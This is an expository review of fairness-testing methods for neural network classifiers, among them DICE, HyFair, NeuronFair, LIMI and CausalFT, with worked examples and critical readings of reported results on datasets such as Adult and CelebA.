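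In the RUNNER experiments, Li and colleagues varied how many neurons per layer they selected. On Adult, with 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the neurons selected, ΔDP was 0.053, 0.048, 0.042 and 0.023, while accuracy fell only from 83.9 to 83.3 percent. Extending the penalty from 5 percent of the neurons to half of them thus more than halved the remaining gap, though it should have added little if only a few neurons were responsible. The number of neurons selected made hardly any difference to ΔEO on Adult. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, selecting fewer neurons gave a slightly smaller ΔDP, 0.189 against 0.215, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

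On CelebA, oversampling, which draws training examples from rare subgroups more often, came close to RUNNER on one measure without looking for neurons. For a network that predicts whether a face is attractive, RUNNER reduced ΔEO from 0.496 to 0.050, and oversampling reduced it to 0.056. Oversampling had no effect on ΔDP for this task, while RUNNER roughly halved it, from 0.450 to 0.215.

Li and colleagues also sorted the neurons by importance and compared their average activations between groups. On Adult, the difference was 0.076 for the top fifth, 0.070 for the second and 0.050 for the fourth, and only the last fifth, at 0.001, was clearly lower. So most of the network responded differently to the two groups, much as most of NeuronFair's chosen layer did to gender. On CelebA, the differences were concentrated in the top fifth, so how localised the bias is may depend on the network and the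 task.

They then set each group of neurons to zero. Removing the most important ones changed the network's loss and precision the most, and on CelebA removing the others had little effect. They didn't measure ΔDP or ΔEO afterward, so the test confirms that these neurons matter for the predictions, but not that removing them would close the gap between the groups.

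## Measuring how severe the discrimination is, from 2023

The search tools return discriminatory instances in bulk without distinguishing how severe they are. ADF found 47,644 of them on Adult with gender as the protected attribute, with no indication of which a developer should address first. One applicant's score might be 0.51 as a man and 0.49 as a woman, while another's might be 0.95 and 0.05, but each counts as one discriminatory instance. The test also ignores the number of different outcomes. With gender, race and age all protected, an applicant whose score changes with almost every combination counts the same as one whose score changes with only one.

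*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) introduced DICE, which ranks cases of discrimination by severity, measured as the amount of information about the protected attributes that reaches the network's output.

### Discrimination in bits

DICE takes one person, creates a version for each of the m combinations of protected values, and runs all the versions through the network. It then groups the output scores into clusters, so that no two scores in a cluster differ by more than 0.025. If the clusters contain n₁, …, n_k versions, the Shannon measure of discrimination is

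Q₁ = log₂ m − Σᵢ (nᵢ/m) · log₂ nᵢ

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one of m versions. The sum is the average number of bits still needed once someone knows which cluster the score is in. The difference is how much information the score gives about the protected attributes.

Suppose the protected attributes are gender, race and age group, with two values each. An applicant then has eight versions, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits identify one of them. If the four male versions score about 0.6 and the four female versions about 0.4, the score reveals gender and nothing else:

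3 − (½ · 2 + ½ · 2) = 1 bit

If race matters as well, so that the scores form four clusters of two versions, the result is

3 − 4 · (¼ · 1) = 2 bits

Monjezi and colleagues base a second measure, Q∞ = log₂ k, on min-entropy. It depends only on the number of clusters, k. The two measures agree only when the clusters are all the same size.

| Cluster sizes | Shannon measure | Min-entropy measure |
|---|---|---|
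| 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 7, 1 | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |
| 4, 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.55 bits | 2 bits |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The Shannon and min-entropy measures can also rank people differently. In an example from the DICE paper with 16 versions of each person, four clusters of four give 2 bits by either measure, while five clusters of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 1.88 bits by Shannon and 2.32 by min-entropy. DICE uses min-entropy for its search because it gives more weight to rare combinations that the network treats differently from the others.

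Neither measure accounts for how far apart the clusters are or which side of the decision threshold they are on. Scores of 0.60, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.72 form four clusters, even though the network approves every version. A change from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the decision, but both scores fit into one cluster and count as zero bits. DICE therefore measures how arbitrarily the score varies, which is only part of what makes discrimination severe.

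### Searching for more clusters

DICE searches for the person with the most clusters and uses the distance between clusters only to break ties. In the global phase, it picks two versions at random from the largest cluster, which is assumed to be the easiest to split. It then changes the non-protected features using ADF's sign rule, up to ten times per starting record. Whenever the number of clusters or the distance between them grows, L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, searches nearby for inputs whose highest and lowest clusters are far apart.

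With a linear score, moving two versions of a person in the same direction can't widen the gap between their scores, but it can still create clusters. Suppose eight versions have raw scores 0.1 apart, from 3.0 to 3.7. The logistic function turns these into probabilities from 95.3 to 97.6 percent, which fit into one cluster. If a change in the other features shifts the scores down to between −0.35 and 0.35, the probabilities range from 41.3 to 58.7 percent and form four clusters of two. The measured discrimination rises from 0 to 2 bits, even though the network gives the protected attributes the same weight as before. A high cluster count therefore partly reflects how close a person is to the decision boundary.

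Monjezi and colleagues ran the search for an hour on each of ten networks and got these average results over ten runs. The Default dataset covers missed credit card payments, the Students dataset covers passing a course, and the two MEPS files are separate datasets from the medical survey.

| Dataset | Versions per person | Most clusters, dataset samples | Most clusters, after search | Test cases with the most clusters |
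|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 6 |
| COMPAS | 12 | 3.1 | 10.2 | 35 |
| German Credit | 16 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 7 |
| Default | 12 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 3,529 |
| Heart disease | 14 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 22 |
| Bank Marketing | 9 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 5,119 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 90 |
| Students | 16 | 1.9 | 10.9 | 16 |
| MEPS 15 | 36 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 3 |
| MEPS 16 | 36 | 9.1 | 19.3 | 2 |

On Adult, the search produced 230,593 test cases, of which about six had the maximum number of clusters, few enough for a developer to read. On Bank Marketing, more than 5,000 cases tied for first place because there are only nine age groups to separate, so the ranking helps much less.

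The tolerance of 0.025 allows about 40 clusters between 0 and 1, so the maximum for Adult is log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits, even though each person has 90 versions. Monjezi and colleagues report 4.05 bits for the Adult network, which corresponds to about 17 clusters. The worst cases had 35.6 clusters, or about 5.2 bits, so the 4.05 figure is probably an average over many test cases.

These numbers reflect the particular networks more than the datasets. Monjezi and colleagues trained each network for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and report accuracies of 100 percent on German Credit and Students and 97.6 percent on COMPAS. The networks in the RUNNER experiments reached about 65 percent on COMPAS. Networks that have memorised their training records may produce more erratic outputs for invented people than a well-trained network would.

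DICE also does well at the older task of finding discriminatory instances. In 15 minutes on Adult with gender, it found 79,000, against 21,600 for NeuronFair, 18,200 for ADF and 10,400 for Aequitas. Its local success rate averaged 78 percent over all datasets, and none of the others exceeded 33 percent. Monjezi and colleagues credit the smoother feedback, because a cluster count can show progress before any decision changes. The same comparison casts doubt on NeuronFair's advantage over ADF. ADF found more instances in 12 of the 21 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and NeuronFair found more in seven.

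### Switching neurons on and off

DICE's debugging stage first chooses a layer. For the test cases from the search, it measures how far each layer's activations move when only the protected values change, and selects the layer with the largest relative increase over the layers before it. It chose the second layer in seven of the ten networks, including the one for Adult, where NeuronFair also chose the second hidden layer. Both methods' choices depend on the scale of the activations, which is a weakness.

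Within the chosen layer, DICE overrides one neuron at a time, the kind of intervention that CARE uses. It fixes the neuron at a positive value for everyone, then at about zero, choosing values that keep the network's accuracy within five percentage points of the original. The neuron's causal effect is the difference in the average number of clusters:

E[k | do(v > 0)] − E[k | do(v ≈ 0)]

If the result is positive, switching the neuron on makes discrimination worse, so DICE recommends switching it off. If the result is negative, DICE recommends keeping the neuron on. The next table lists the effect of following each recommendation for the highest-ranked neuron of each kind. A dash means DICE found no such neuron.

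| Dataset | Average clusters: original / off / on | Accuracy: original / off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 22.7 / 18.2 / 18.7 | 88.2 / 85.0 / 85.0% |
| COMPAS | 5.2 / – / 2.7 | 97.6 / – / 97.1% |
| German Credit | 5.1 / 4.6 / 3.5 | 100 / 99.2 / 95.6% |
| Default | 8.1 / 6.7 / 7.7 | 82.7 / 82.2 / 82.6% |
| Heart disease | 6.9 / – / 6.6 | 96.0 / – / 91.6% |
| Bank Marketing | 6.0 / 4.3 / 3.2 | 92.3 / 90.1 / 89.3% |
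| Diabetes | 3.9 / 2.9 / 3.6 | 99.3 / 95.6 / 96.5% |
| Students | 6.4 / 5.8 / 2.3 | 100 / 97.0 / 98.0% |
| MEPS 15 | 9.4 / – / 6.9 | 89.8 / – / 86.6% |
| MEPS 16 | 7.4 / 7.0 / 6.3 | 91.3 / 90.6 / 90.3% |

A single neuron made a large difference on Students and COMPAS. On Adult, switching off neuron 15 or fixing neuron 19 at a positive value removed about a fifth of the clusters, but left more than 18 clusters and lowered accuracy by three points. The six highest-ranked neurons on Adult had effects of 10 to 18 percent each. None stands out, which suggests that the discrimination is spread over much of the layer.

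These are interventions, so they are better evidence of causation than activation differences. But a fixed neuron adds a constant to everyone's score, which can by itself push people away from the boundary, where the same gaps in raw score produce fewer clusters. This may have happened with Bank Marketing. About 88 percent of the clients in that dataset declined the deposit, so a network that always predicts "no" would have a single cluster and be nearly as accurate as the repaired network, which was 89.3 percent accurate.

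*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) built DICE's ideas into a code editor extension that trains its own network on the developer's dataset. On Adult, it again picked the second layer, but its top neurons were 30, 17 and 8. This doesn't contradict DICE, because neurons within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so a neuron identified in one trained network can't be looked up in another.

Using FairLint-DL's severity scores, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari report that 96 percent of the people tested on Adult and all of those tested on German Credit were discriminated against. But their printed formula can give a high score where there is no discrimination, because it averages the predicted probabilities over a person's versions and then takes the entropy of that average. A network that gave every version the same probability of 65 percent would not discriminate, but would score 0.93 bits, close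 to the mean of 0.935 on German Credit. Under their threshold of 0.1 bits, anyone whose average probability is between about 1.3 and 98.7 percent counts as discriminated against.

A second measure in the same tool divides a person's lowest probability of a favourable outcome by their highest. It averaged 0.94 on German Credit, so changing age and gender barely affected most people's chances. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari interpret the contrast with the first measure as a disagreement between individual and group fairness. But they define both measures person by person, so a likelier explanation is that the first mostly measures how unsure the network is.

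### HyFair: a solver followed by a random search

DICE can miss severe cases and can't establish that there are none. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines a search for clusters with a constraint solver. Its tool, HyFair, describes two copies of the network as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU unit is active. The copies receive the same non-protected features, but their protected features may differ. The solver looks for the largest possible difference between their outputs. If this is at most 0.05, no person can have two clusters. If it is larger, the solver returns a person for whom the scores differ.

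Using the solver alone to find ten or 20 clusters would require that many copies of the network, which quickly becomes impractical. HyFair instead starts from the first violation and searches for more clusters by simulated annealing. The search always moves to a candidate with more clusters, and it accepts one with fewer with probability exp(−d/T), where d is the number of clusters lost and T is a "temperature" setting. Accepting some worse candidates helps the search escape from inputs that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

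Akash and colleagues tested 20 existing networks for Adult and Bank Marketing. On AC2, one of the Adult networks, the most severe violation HyFair's solver found in each run averaged 17.8 clusters, against 8.7 for Fairify, an earlier verification tool. HyFair's solver found about 19 violations per run and Fairify fewer than one, so Fairify had far fewer chances to find a severe case.

In the second stage, four hours of annealing found an average of 2,245 counterexamples on AC2. About four of them reached 19 clusters, the maximum found, out of the 20 that the tolerance of 0.05 allows, so severe cases are evidently rare among the violations. Annealing contributed little to finding them, since a plain random walk reached an average maximum of 18.8 clusters. On six of the 12 Adult networks, both searches reached 20 clusters, which means that for at least one invented person on each network, changing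 only the protected attributes moved the score through its entire range.

The solver's negative results need more caution. Akash and colleagues treat two Bank Marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, as certified free of violations. But in their own comparison, Fairify found violations in both, with an average maximum of 5.2 clusters on BM7. The two results can't both be right for the same network and permitted inputs, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict.

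### Rules about applicants and changes to neurons

HyFair also produces rules that describe the severe cases by their input features. It generates 5,000 variations on the worst cases, counts the clusters for each, and labels the 5 percent with the most clusters "high". A decision tree learns to separate these from the rest, and each path to a "high" leaf becomes a rule. HyFair tests each rule by sampling people who don't match it, and keeps the rule only if they have far fewer clusters.

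For AC2, one rule describes people who work between 39 and 64 hours a week for certain types of employer, were born in certain countries, are not married to a civilian spouse, and have capital gains of at most $11,000. People who matched HyFair's rules for this network had 11.7 clusters on average, and those who did not had 2.5.

A developer can use such a rule without access to the network's weights. The simplest use is a guardrail that withholds an automatic decision from anyone who matches the rule. With guardrails, the number of discriminatory instances found by the annealing fell from 2,245 to 955 on AC2 and from 1,662 to seven on AC12, another Adult network, but rose from 1,927 to 2,316 on AC1. Retraining on the discovered cases was less reliable. It reduced the instances on AC2 to 1,244 but raised the maximum number of clusters from 19 to 20, and on AC8 it increased both.

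The reported accuracy is the same with and without guardrails, so it can't reflect the drawbacks of withholding decisions. Someone still has to decide those cases, and a rule that covers many applicants could put them at a new disadvantage.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes Remi, a tool that learns rules directly from pairs, each made up of a person and their altered counterpart. Remi labels each pair by whether the program treats the two alike, then trains a tree on those labels. In a small hiring program with a known flaw, where ethnicity affects the rank of an applicant's college, guardrails built from 97 rules reduced the number of discriminatory cases from 2,250 to two. On neural networks, the reduction was 40 to 70 percent. The rules probably fit the hiring program better because that program, like a tree,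 decides using a few simple thresholds.

Switching off neuron 15 changes the network for everybody without withholding any decisions, but a developer can't learn from the neuron alone which applicants were at risk or what to look for in the training data. A neuron-level explanation also requires white-box access, and retraining makes it obsolete. The feature rules may need updating after retraining too, but a loan officer or auditor can read them and object. Rules offer a quick way to send known problem cases in a deployed system to a human, while neurons are more useful to someone who intends to change the model and can test the result.

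FairLint-DL displays both kinds of output side by side, but its feature explanations cover predictions rather than discrimination. They use LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. On Adult, SHAP ranks education first, age second and race near the bottom. Education can be the main reason for a high predicted income without being a reason why two versions of the same person get different predictions. The trees in HyFair and Remi are trained on those differences, so they are the better guide to discrimination.

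### Estimating the worst case with extreme value theory

Cluster searches find the most erratic treatment of any person the search can construct. Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, ask how large the effect of a protected attribute is likely to get in the next thousand or so decisions. For a person with non-protected features x in group z, they define counterfactual discrimination as

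CD(x, z) = f(x, z′) − f(x, z)

where f is the predicted probability of the favourable outcome and z′ is the other group. A value of 0.3 means that switching groups would raise the person's chances by 30 points. Unlike a cluster count, this measures the size of the change.

Engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models only the largest values, to estimate, for example, the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Monjezi and colleagues compute CD for everyone in a group and check whether the largest values, from the top ten to the top 50, thin out fast enough to support an estimate. If the values don't, they use a generative model to add synthetic people who resemble the group. Finally, they fit a curve for the tail to the top 50 values.

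On the Adult dataset, with a six-layer network, the average effects for Black and white people differed by 0.07, while the difference in the fitted tails was 0.13. The fit also yields return levels, the largest value to expect in a given number of decisions. The return level for 1,000 decisions was 0.42 for Black people and 0.14 for white people. The averages alone would not have shown how much race could matter to an individual.

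Monjezi and colleagues then trained the network with exponentiated gradient, a standard method for reducing differences between groups. The groups' error rates became more similar, but the return levels for 2,000 decisions rose from 0.47 to 0.81 for Black people and from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people. Race could now determine almost the whole outcome for some people in both groups.

The paper's summary measure, extreme counterfactual discrimination (ECD), would not show that both groups' tails got worse. ECD is the difference between the two groups' tail estimates, and its size fell from 0.13 to about 0.07 because both tails had grown. The main finding on repair, that four methods aimed at average fairness increased ECD in 35 percent of cases, has the same limitation. It counts cases where the gap between the tails widened and omits cases like this one, where both tails got worse but the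 gap did not widen. Each group's return levels are more informative.

The reliability of the extrapolation depends on the tail's shape, ξ. If ξ is negative, the values have an upper limit. If it is zero, their probability falls exponentially, and if it is positive, the tail is heavy and much larger values remain possible. Monjezi and colleagues consider worst-case estimates valid when ξ is negative or near zero, which they found in 76 of 80 fits. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives reason to doubt that so few values are enough to estimate ξ reliably. In tests of toxic output from language models, ξ appeared to differ by 0.28 between two conditions when estimated from 100 values above the threshold, but by only 0.009 with about 15 times as much data. A goodness-of-fit test had not detected a problem with the earlier estimate.

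The usual formula for the standard error of ξ, which Zhou also uses, is (1 + ξ)/√n for n values above the threshold. For the Adult network, with ξ = −0.08 and n = 50, this gives about 0.13, while Monjezi and colleagues report 0.01. With the larger error, the data are compatible with either a bounded tail or a heavy one. Other fits they count as valid have shapes of −141 and −347 and a scale that rounds to zero at two decimal places, which probably means that the largest values were almost identical and there was no tail to model. The largest CD a tester has observed is a lower bound on the true worst case, as Monjezi and colleagues note, and it does not depend on assumptions about the tail.

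## Whether the generated inputs describe possible people

Almost all the discriminatory instances in these experiments are invented records. In ADF's worked example, the search changed a person's country of birth from missing to country 39 only because it treats the country codes as ordered numbers.

The new record still describes a possible person. It shows that the network would treat a man and a woman with that profile differently, but not that it would do so for the profile of the real respondent the search started from. Other generated records describe people who could not exist, and what they prove is less clear.

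### Permitted values and impossible combinations

Clipping checks each attribute separately. It would correct the age of a generated person aged 150, an example given by Zheng and colleagues. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, object that the search tools can still generate cases that break real-world rules, such as a loan approved for a ten-year-old. On the Adult dataset, where ages run from 17 to 90, clipping would correct the ten-year-old's age too. But it would accept a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate who works 99 hours a week, because each value is within its range.

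Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, count 4.81 billion possible records for their version of the Adult dataset and 45,222 actual ones, or about one for every 106,000 possible combinations of feature values. Many of the combinations missing from the data are ordinary, but a search that changes several features at once cannot distinguish them from the absurd ones.

Changing only the protected attribute can also create a contradiction. The Adult dataset has a column for a person's relationship within the household, with values such as husband and wife. If a tester changes a husband's gender, the result is a female husband. Almost no records in the data have this combination, so training did little to determine the network's output for it. A changed prediction may be an arbitrary response to a contradictory record, and weak evidence of how the network treats women.

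The same test can miss real discrimination. Suppose a network ignores the gender column but gives husbands a higher score than wives with the same job and education. Changing gender alone never changes its decision, so the network has no discriminatory instances under this test.

Xiao and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how closely the attributes in their datasets are related, and concluded that the protected attributes are not significantly correlated with any others. The average correlation for Adult was 0.09, but an average can hide one strong relationship. If gender had a correlation of 0.6 with one feature and 0.04 with each of 11 others, the average would also be about 0.09. Rank correlation also depends on how the categories are numbered. If wives have code 0, husbands code 2 and some other mostly female category code 4, the correlation with gender can be close to zero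 even though the code almost determines gender.

### Replacing words in text

Text has no numerical ranges to clip to, so ADF's text version replaces words with similar ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on networks that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They used about 127,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and 313,000 from a competition run by Google and its sister company Jigsaw. The protected attributes were country, ethnicity, race and religion, and a tester had to write a list of words for each by hand. A comment is a discriminatory instance if replacing a word from one of these lists with another from the same list changes the comment's label.

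The networks receive each word as an embedding, a list of 50 numbers that places words with similar uses close together, so the gradient for a word is also a list of 50 numbers. For each word outside the protected list, ADF compares the gradients in the original comment and its partner, and takes the largest difference among the 50 numbers as the word's impact. It replaces the word with the greatest impact with one of the ten most similar words, using the gradient to choose among them. Selecting words by the difference in gradients suits the aim of separating the two outputs better than ADF's rule for tables does, since that rule changes only features whose gradients agree in sign.

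In the worked example, the protected attribute is ethnicity. The comment criticises a list of racist terms and includes the words "many of the terms related to Jews and African Americans". Replacing "African" with "Latino" did not change the label. ADF then identified "Jews" as the non-protected word with the greatest impact and replaced it with "Gypsies", which made the comment a discriminatory instance.

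"Gypsies" is a name, often an offensive one, for an ethnic group. ADF therefore changed which ethnic group the comment was about but treated the edit as neutral. The final pair still meets the definition, because its two versions differ only in "African" and "Latino" and receive different labels. But the two versions had the same label before the edit, so one of them must have changed label when "Gypsies" replaced "Jews". This change is also evidence that the network responds to the names of ethnic groups, but ADF does not count it.

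The other candidates for replacing "Jews" included "Christians", "Germans" and "Nazis". Words with similar embeddings appear in similar contexts but don't necessarily have similar meanings. Changing "Jews" to "Nazis" could justify a different label from a toxicity classifier.

Zhang and colleagues checked the quality of the generated texts only with automatic scores. On average, ADF changed 3.13 words per comment, fewer than random substitution did. One of the scores, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. In the example comment, replacing "Jews" with "Nazis" gives a score of 38/40 = 0.95, the same as replacing it with a true synonym. Asking human readers would have been a better test of whether the meaning survived.

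The comparison with random substitution covers 16 combinations of dataset, network and protected attribute. The first two rows of the table are totals over all 16, and the last two are averages.

| | Random substitution | ADF |
|---|---|---|
| New discriminatory instances, global phase | 521 | 2,105 |
| Discriminatory instances, local phase | 962,025 | 2,472,248 |
| Success rate, local phase | 82.7% | 91.7% |
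| Seconds to find 5,000 instances | 1,109 | 1,198 |

Averaged over the 16 combinations, ADF found 2.68 times as many instances as random substitution in the local phase. Most of this lead came from having more starting points, as it did on tables. Each starting point led to about 884 instances with ADF and 793 with random substitution, a difference of 11 percent. Random substitution reached 5,000 instances sooner in ten of the 16 combinations, because computing gradients for these networks takes longer than replacing a word at random.

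A slower version of ADF, based on an attack called HotFlip, estimates the effect of every candidate replacement for every word. It found 4,947 new instances in the global phase, but each round took 3.95 seconds instead of 0.83.

The most convincing result in these experiments comes from real comments, without any search. Of the 13,616 tested, counting each comment once for every network and attribute, 692 (about 5 percent) were discriminatory instances, meaning that the label changed when ADF changed only the group the comment named. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even this figure should be read with some care, because words such as "black" and "white" may refer to colours. The word lists also can't cover every expression of an attribute, such as "he" and "she" for gender.

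### Changing gender in a photograph

A photograph has no gender column to change. Zheng and colleagues get around this with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that fools a classifier. The networks they tested are face detectors, which decide whether an image contains a face at all. Their method has three steps:

1. They take the detector's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, freeze their weights, and train new layers on top to predict gender. The resulting gender classifiers were 92.8 and 94.4 percent accurate.
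2. They use the fast gradient sign method to find a perturbation that flips the gender classifier's prediction.
3. NeuronFair adds a second perturbation to the photograph, and the detector then judges the image with and without the gender perturbation. If it finds a face in only one of the two, the image counts as a discriminatory instance.

Such perturbations can change the classifier's label while leaving the image looking the same to people, so a photograph of a woman that the classifier now labels "male" most likely still shows a woman.

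The gender classifier also shares its convolutional layers with the detector under test. A perturbation that disturbs these layers enough to flip the gender prediction may also disturb face detection, even if the detector doesn't use gender. Zheng and colleagues report no control for this, such as repeating the test with random noise of the same size or with a perturbation that flips an unrelated attribute like whether the person wears glasses.

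They do discuss the related concern that a perturbation meant to change one attribute may also change another. They answer that perturbations do not transfer reliably, so the slight change to the other attribute will not affect the search. This leaves open whether the perturbation changed gender at all. If it doesn't transfer, a second, separately trained gender classifier would probably still predict the original gender, which suggests that the face has not changed.

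NeuronFair found more instances than the two older gradient tools in all four tests. The table lists the number of instances and the success rate. The faces come from two public collections, CelebA and LFW.

| Faces and protected attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 1,087 (11.6%) | 2,895 (12.5%) | 10,578 (69.9%) |
| CelebA, race | 11,908 (33.5%) | 25,180 (59.9%) | 51,529 (90.2%) |
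| LFW, gender | 1,204 (33.2%) | 1,105 (40.1%) | 3,950 (61.4%) |
| LFW, race | 2,269 (31.7%) | 5,304 (62.4%) | 5,457 (64.2%) |

For race on CelebA, the 51,529 instances equal 86 percent of the 60,000 faces. The unaltered detector was wrong on about one image in 600. A test that can make it fail on almost any face probably measures its general weakness to adversarial perturbations more than its treatment of particular groups. Zheng and colleagues suggest that race is easier to change than gender because it mostly concerns skin colour. But a perturbation can mislead the classifier about race without making anyone's skin look lighter or darker.

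Retraining the detectors on NeuronFair's instances reduced their AUC by 54 percent on average, while the rate of correct detections fell by less than 1 percent. The AUC here is Zheng and colleagues' summary of activation differences. It is computed from perturbed pairs of the same kind as the retraining instances, so the reduction shows that the detectors became less sensitive to such perturbations. Ordinary training against adversarial examples might well have the same effect.

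### Generating a different face

DeepFAIT, Zhang and colleagues' tool for face classifiers, changes the visible face. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator classifies examples as real or artificial. DeepFAIT's version, CycleGAN, has one generator for each direction of change, for example one that turns white faces into Black faces and one that does the reverse.

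CycleGAN can be trained without photographs of the same person as a member of both groups, which don't exist. Training combines three goals. The altered face should pass for a real photograph from the other group, it should stay close to the original image, and the second generator should be able to turn it back into the original. The last two goals discourage the generator from replacing the person with someone else.

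This comes much closer to what a fairness test is meant to measure, but it can change too much. If the photographs of two groups also differ in hairstyle, make-up or lighting, the generator may learn to change those as well, because that helps it fool the discriminator. The lighting could then be the cause of a different prediction. And if the network's task is to name the person in the photograph, it may be right to give a different name when the face's apparent race changes.

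The choice of image pairs also affects which neurons DeepFAIT selects as fairness-related. For each neuron, its Kruskal–Wallis test ranks all N pairs by activation difference and computes

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) · Σ R_f² / n_f − 3(N + 1)

The sum runs over the two sets of pairs, those with changed and those with unchanged predictions. n_f is the number of pairs in each set, and R_f is the sum of their ranks. Suppose three pairs with an unchanged prediction have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and three with a changed prediction have ranks 4, 5 and 6. The rank sums are 6 and 15, so H = 12/42 · (12 + 75) − 21 = 3.86. This just exceeds 3.84, the threshold at the usual 5 percent significance level.

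The test doesn't show which part of the altered image changed the prediction. If CycleGAN tends to change the lighting along with race, a neuron that responds to lighting can pass the test.

### Searching among plausible records

Xiao and colleagues' *Latent Imitator* introduces LIMI, a tool that applies a GAN to tables. The GAN's trained generator turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into a record. LIMI searches the space of these vectors, called the latent space. Because the generator has learned to imitate real records, a small step in latent space should lead from one plausible record to another. For example, a step that changes a person's age from 40 to 18 should tend to change marital status and education too.

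LIMI first approximates the classifier's decision boundary in latent space. It generates a million records, gets the classifier's prediction for each, keeps those with a confidence above 70 percent, and fits a flat boundary between the two classes:

w·z + b = 0

It then moves every latent vector straight to this boundary in a single step. With w_u and b_u as w and b divided by the length of w, the new vector is

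z₀ = z − (w_u·z + b_u) · w_u

For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and z = (2, 1), then w_u = (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is one unit from the boundary. The step takes it to (1.4, 0.2). Since the real boundary is probably curved, LIMI also tries the points 0.3 units to either side. It turns the three vectors into records and changes the protected attribute in each, stopping at the first discriminatory instance. This requires only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

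Xiao and colleagues measure naturalness by averaging two scores that compare the generated instances with the original dataset. One measures how closely the distribution of each column matches, and the other how closely the relationships between pairs of columns match. The average ranges from 0 to 1. LIMI scored above 0.8 in every test and improved on the other tools by 19.65 percent on average. It was also faster, finding 86,065 discriminatory instances in an hour on Adult with gender as the protected attribute, while NeuronFair found 12,791 and ADF 11,540.

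The naturalness score describes a set of records as a whole, not each record. If one record in ten described a female husband and the rest followed the original data exactly, the score for the gender and relationship columns would still be at least 0.9. A perfect score is also not a sensible target. The real people for whom the model's decision depends on gender may differ from the population as a whole, for instance because they are closer to the decision boundary, so even a set containing only them could score below 1.

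The score also covers only the first record in each pair, which LIMI generates with the GAN. LIMI creates the second record in the usual way, by changing only the protected attribute, so a plausible record of a male husband is still paired with a record of a female husband. LIMI therefore produces fewer impossible starting profiles but does not solve the problem of correlated features.

### Using causal relationships to guide the search

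Du and Chen's tool, CausalFT, takes correlated features into account and can be combined with existing search tools, including ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair. It uses the training data to build a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It then looks for features that lie directly between the protected attribute and the outcome, and selects the one with the largest estimated effect. For Adult, it paired gender with relationship, race with country of birth, and age with marital status.

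During the search, the two records in a pair may differ in both the protected attribute and its companion feature, and these two features stay fixed while the others change. One pair on Adult was a separated man and a married woman. Such a pair doesn't meet the definition of individual discrimination, so CausalFT tries to repair it by finding a real test record that differs from one of the two only in gender and receives a different prediction. About 24 percent of the pairs needed this repair, and it succeeded for about 81 percent of those.

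The tool therefore uses the relationship between gender and marital status to guide where it searches, but not to construct a man's female counterpart. The final pair differs only in gender, whereas a counterfactual test of the kind described at the start would have changed both features together and kept the result.

The causal graph deserves some scepticism. Du and Chen describe age as affecting marital status and marital status as affecting gender, but marriage does not change a person's gender. LiNGAM, the method that produced the graph, assumes linear relationships and here receives category codes as numbers. Du and Chen defend it by showing that its graphs varied less than those of two other methods when they resampled the data, but a stable method can make the same mistake on every sample. They also name relationship as gender's companion feature in their results but use marital status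 in the worked example.

CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons across eight datasets, four models, six search tools and three measures. On a Dutch census dataset with gender as the protected attribute, for example, NeuronFair found about 3,440 discriminatory instances among 10,000 generated records with CausalFT and 3,020 without it. Choosing the companion feature by causal effect did better than choosing it by correlation in 64 percent of comparisons. The three measures are the share of discriminatory instances and two gaps between groups, so none is a measure of naturalness.

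Du and Chen instead rely on rules to keep the records realistic. Every value must occur in the data, and at least one record in each pair must come from the real test data. The second rule is strict because it makes every instance either a real record or a real record with its protected attribute changed.

The reported numbers are hard to reconcile with this rule. German Credit has 1,000 records, of which 300 would be available for testing. If gender has two values, these records and their altered copies give at most 600 discriminatory instances. If the experiments instead used the dataset's combined gender and marital status attribute, which has five values, the limit would be 1,500. But the best result for gender on this dataset corresponds to about 3,300 instances among 10,000 records. Either the experiments applied the rule more loosely or the counts include something else, so the rule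 doesn't prove that the instances are realistic.

### What an impossible person can still reveal

If two inputs differ only in the protected attribute and receive different decisions, the classifier uses that attribute, even if nobody could have such a profile. If a bank promises that its model never uses sex, a pair that includes a profile listed as both "female" and "husband" is enough to refute the promise.

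How much further the finding extends depends on the model. In a linear model, gender has the same weight for everyone, so a difference in scores between an impossible pair is also present in every possible pair. A neural network can use gender in one region of the input domain and ignore it elsewhere. Suppose one of its neurons computes

max(0, age + 5 · gender − 90)

with gender coded as 1 for men and 0 for women, and gender has no other effect on the network. The neuron outputs zero for everyone aged 85 or under, so gender matters only for people older than that. A search that pushes ages up to the limit of 90 could find thousands of discriminatory instances while almost every real applicant is unaffected.

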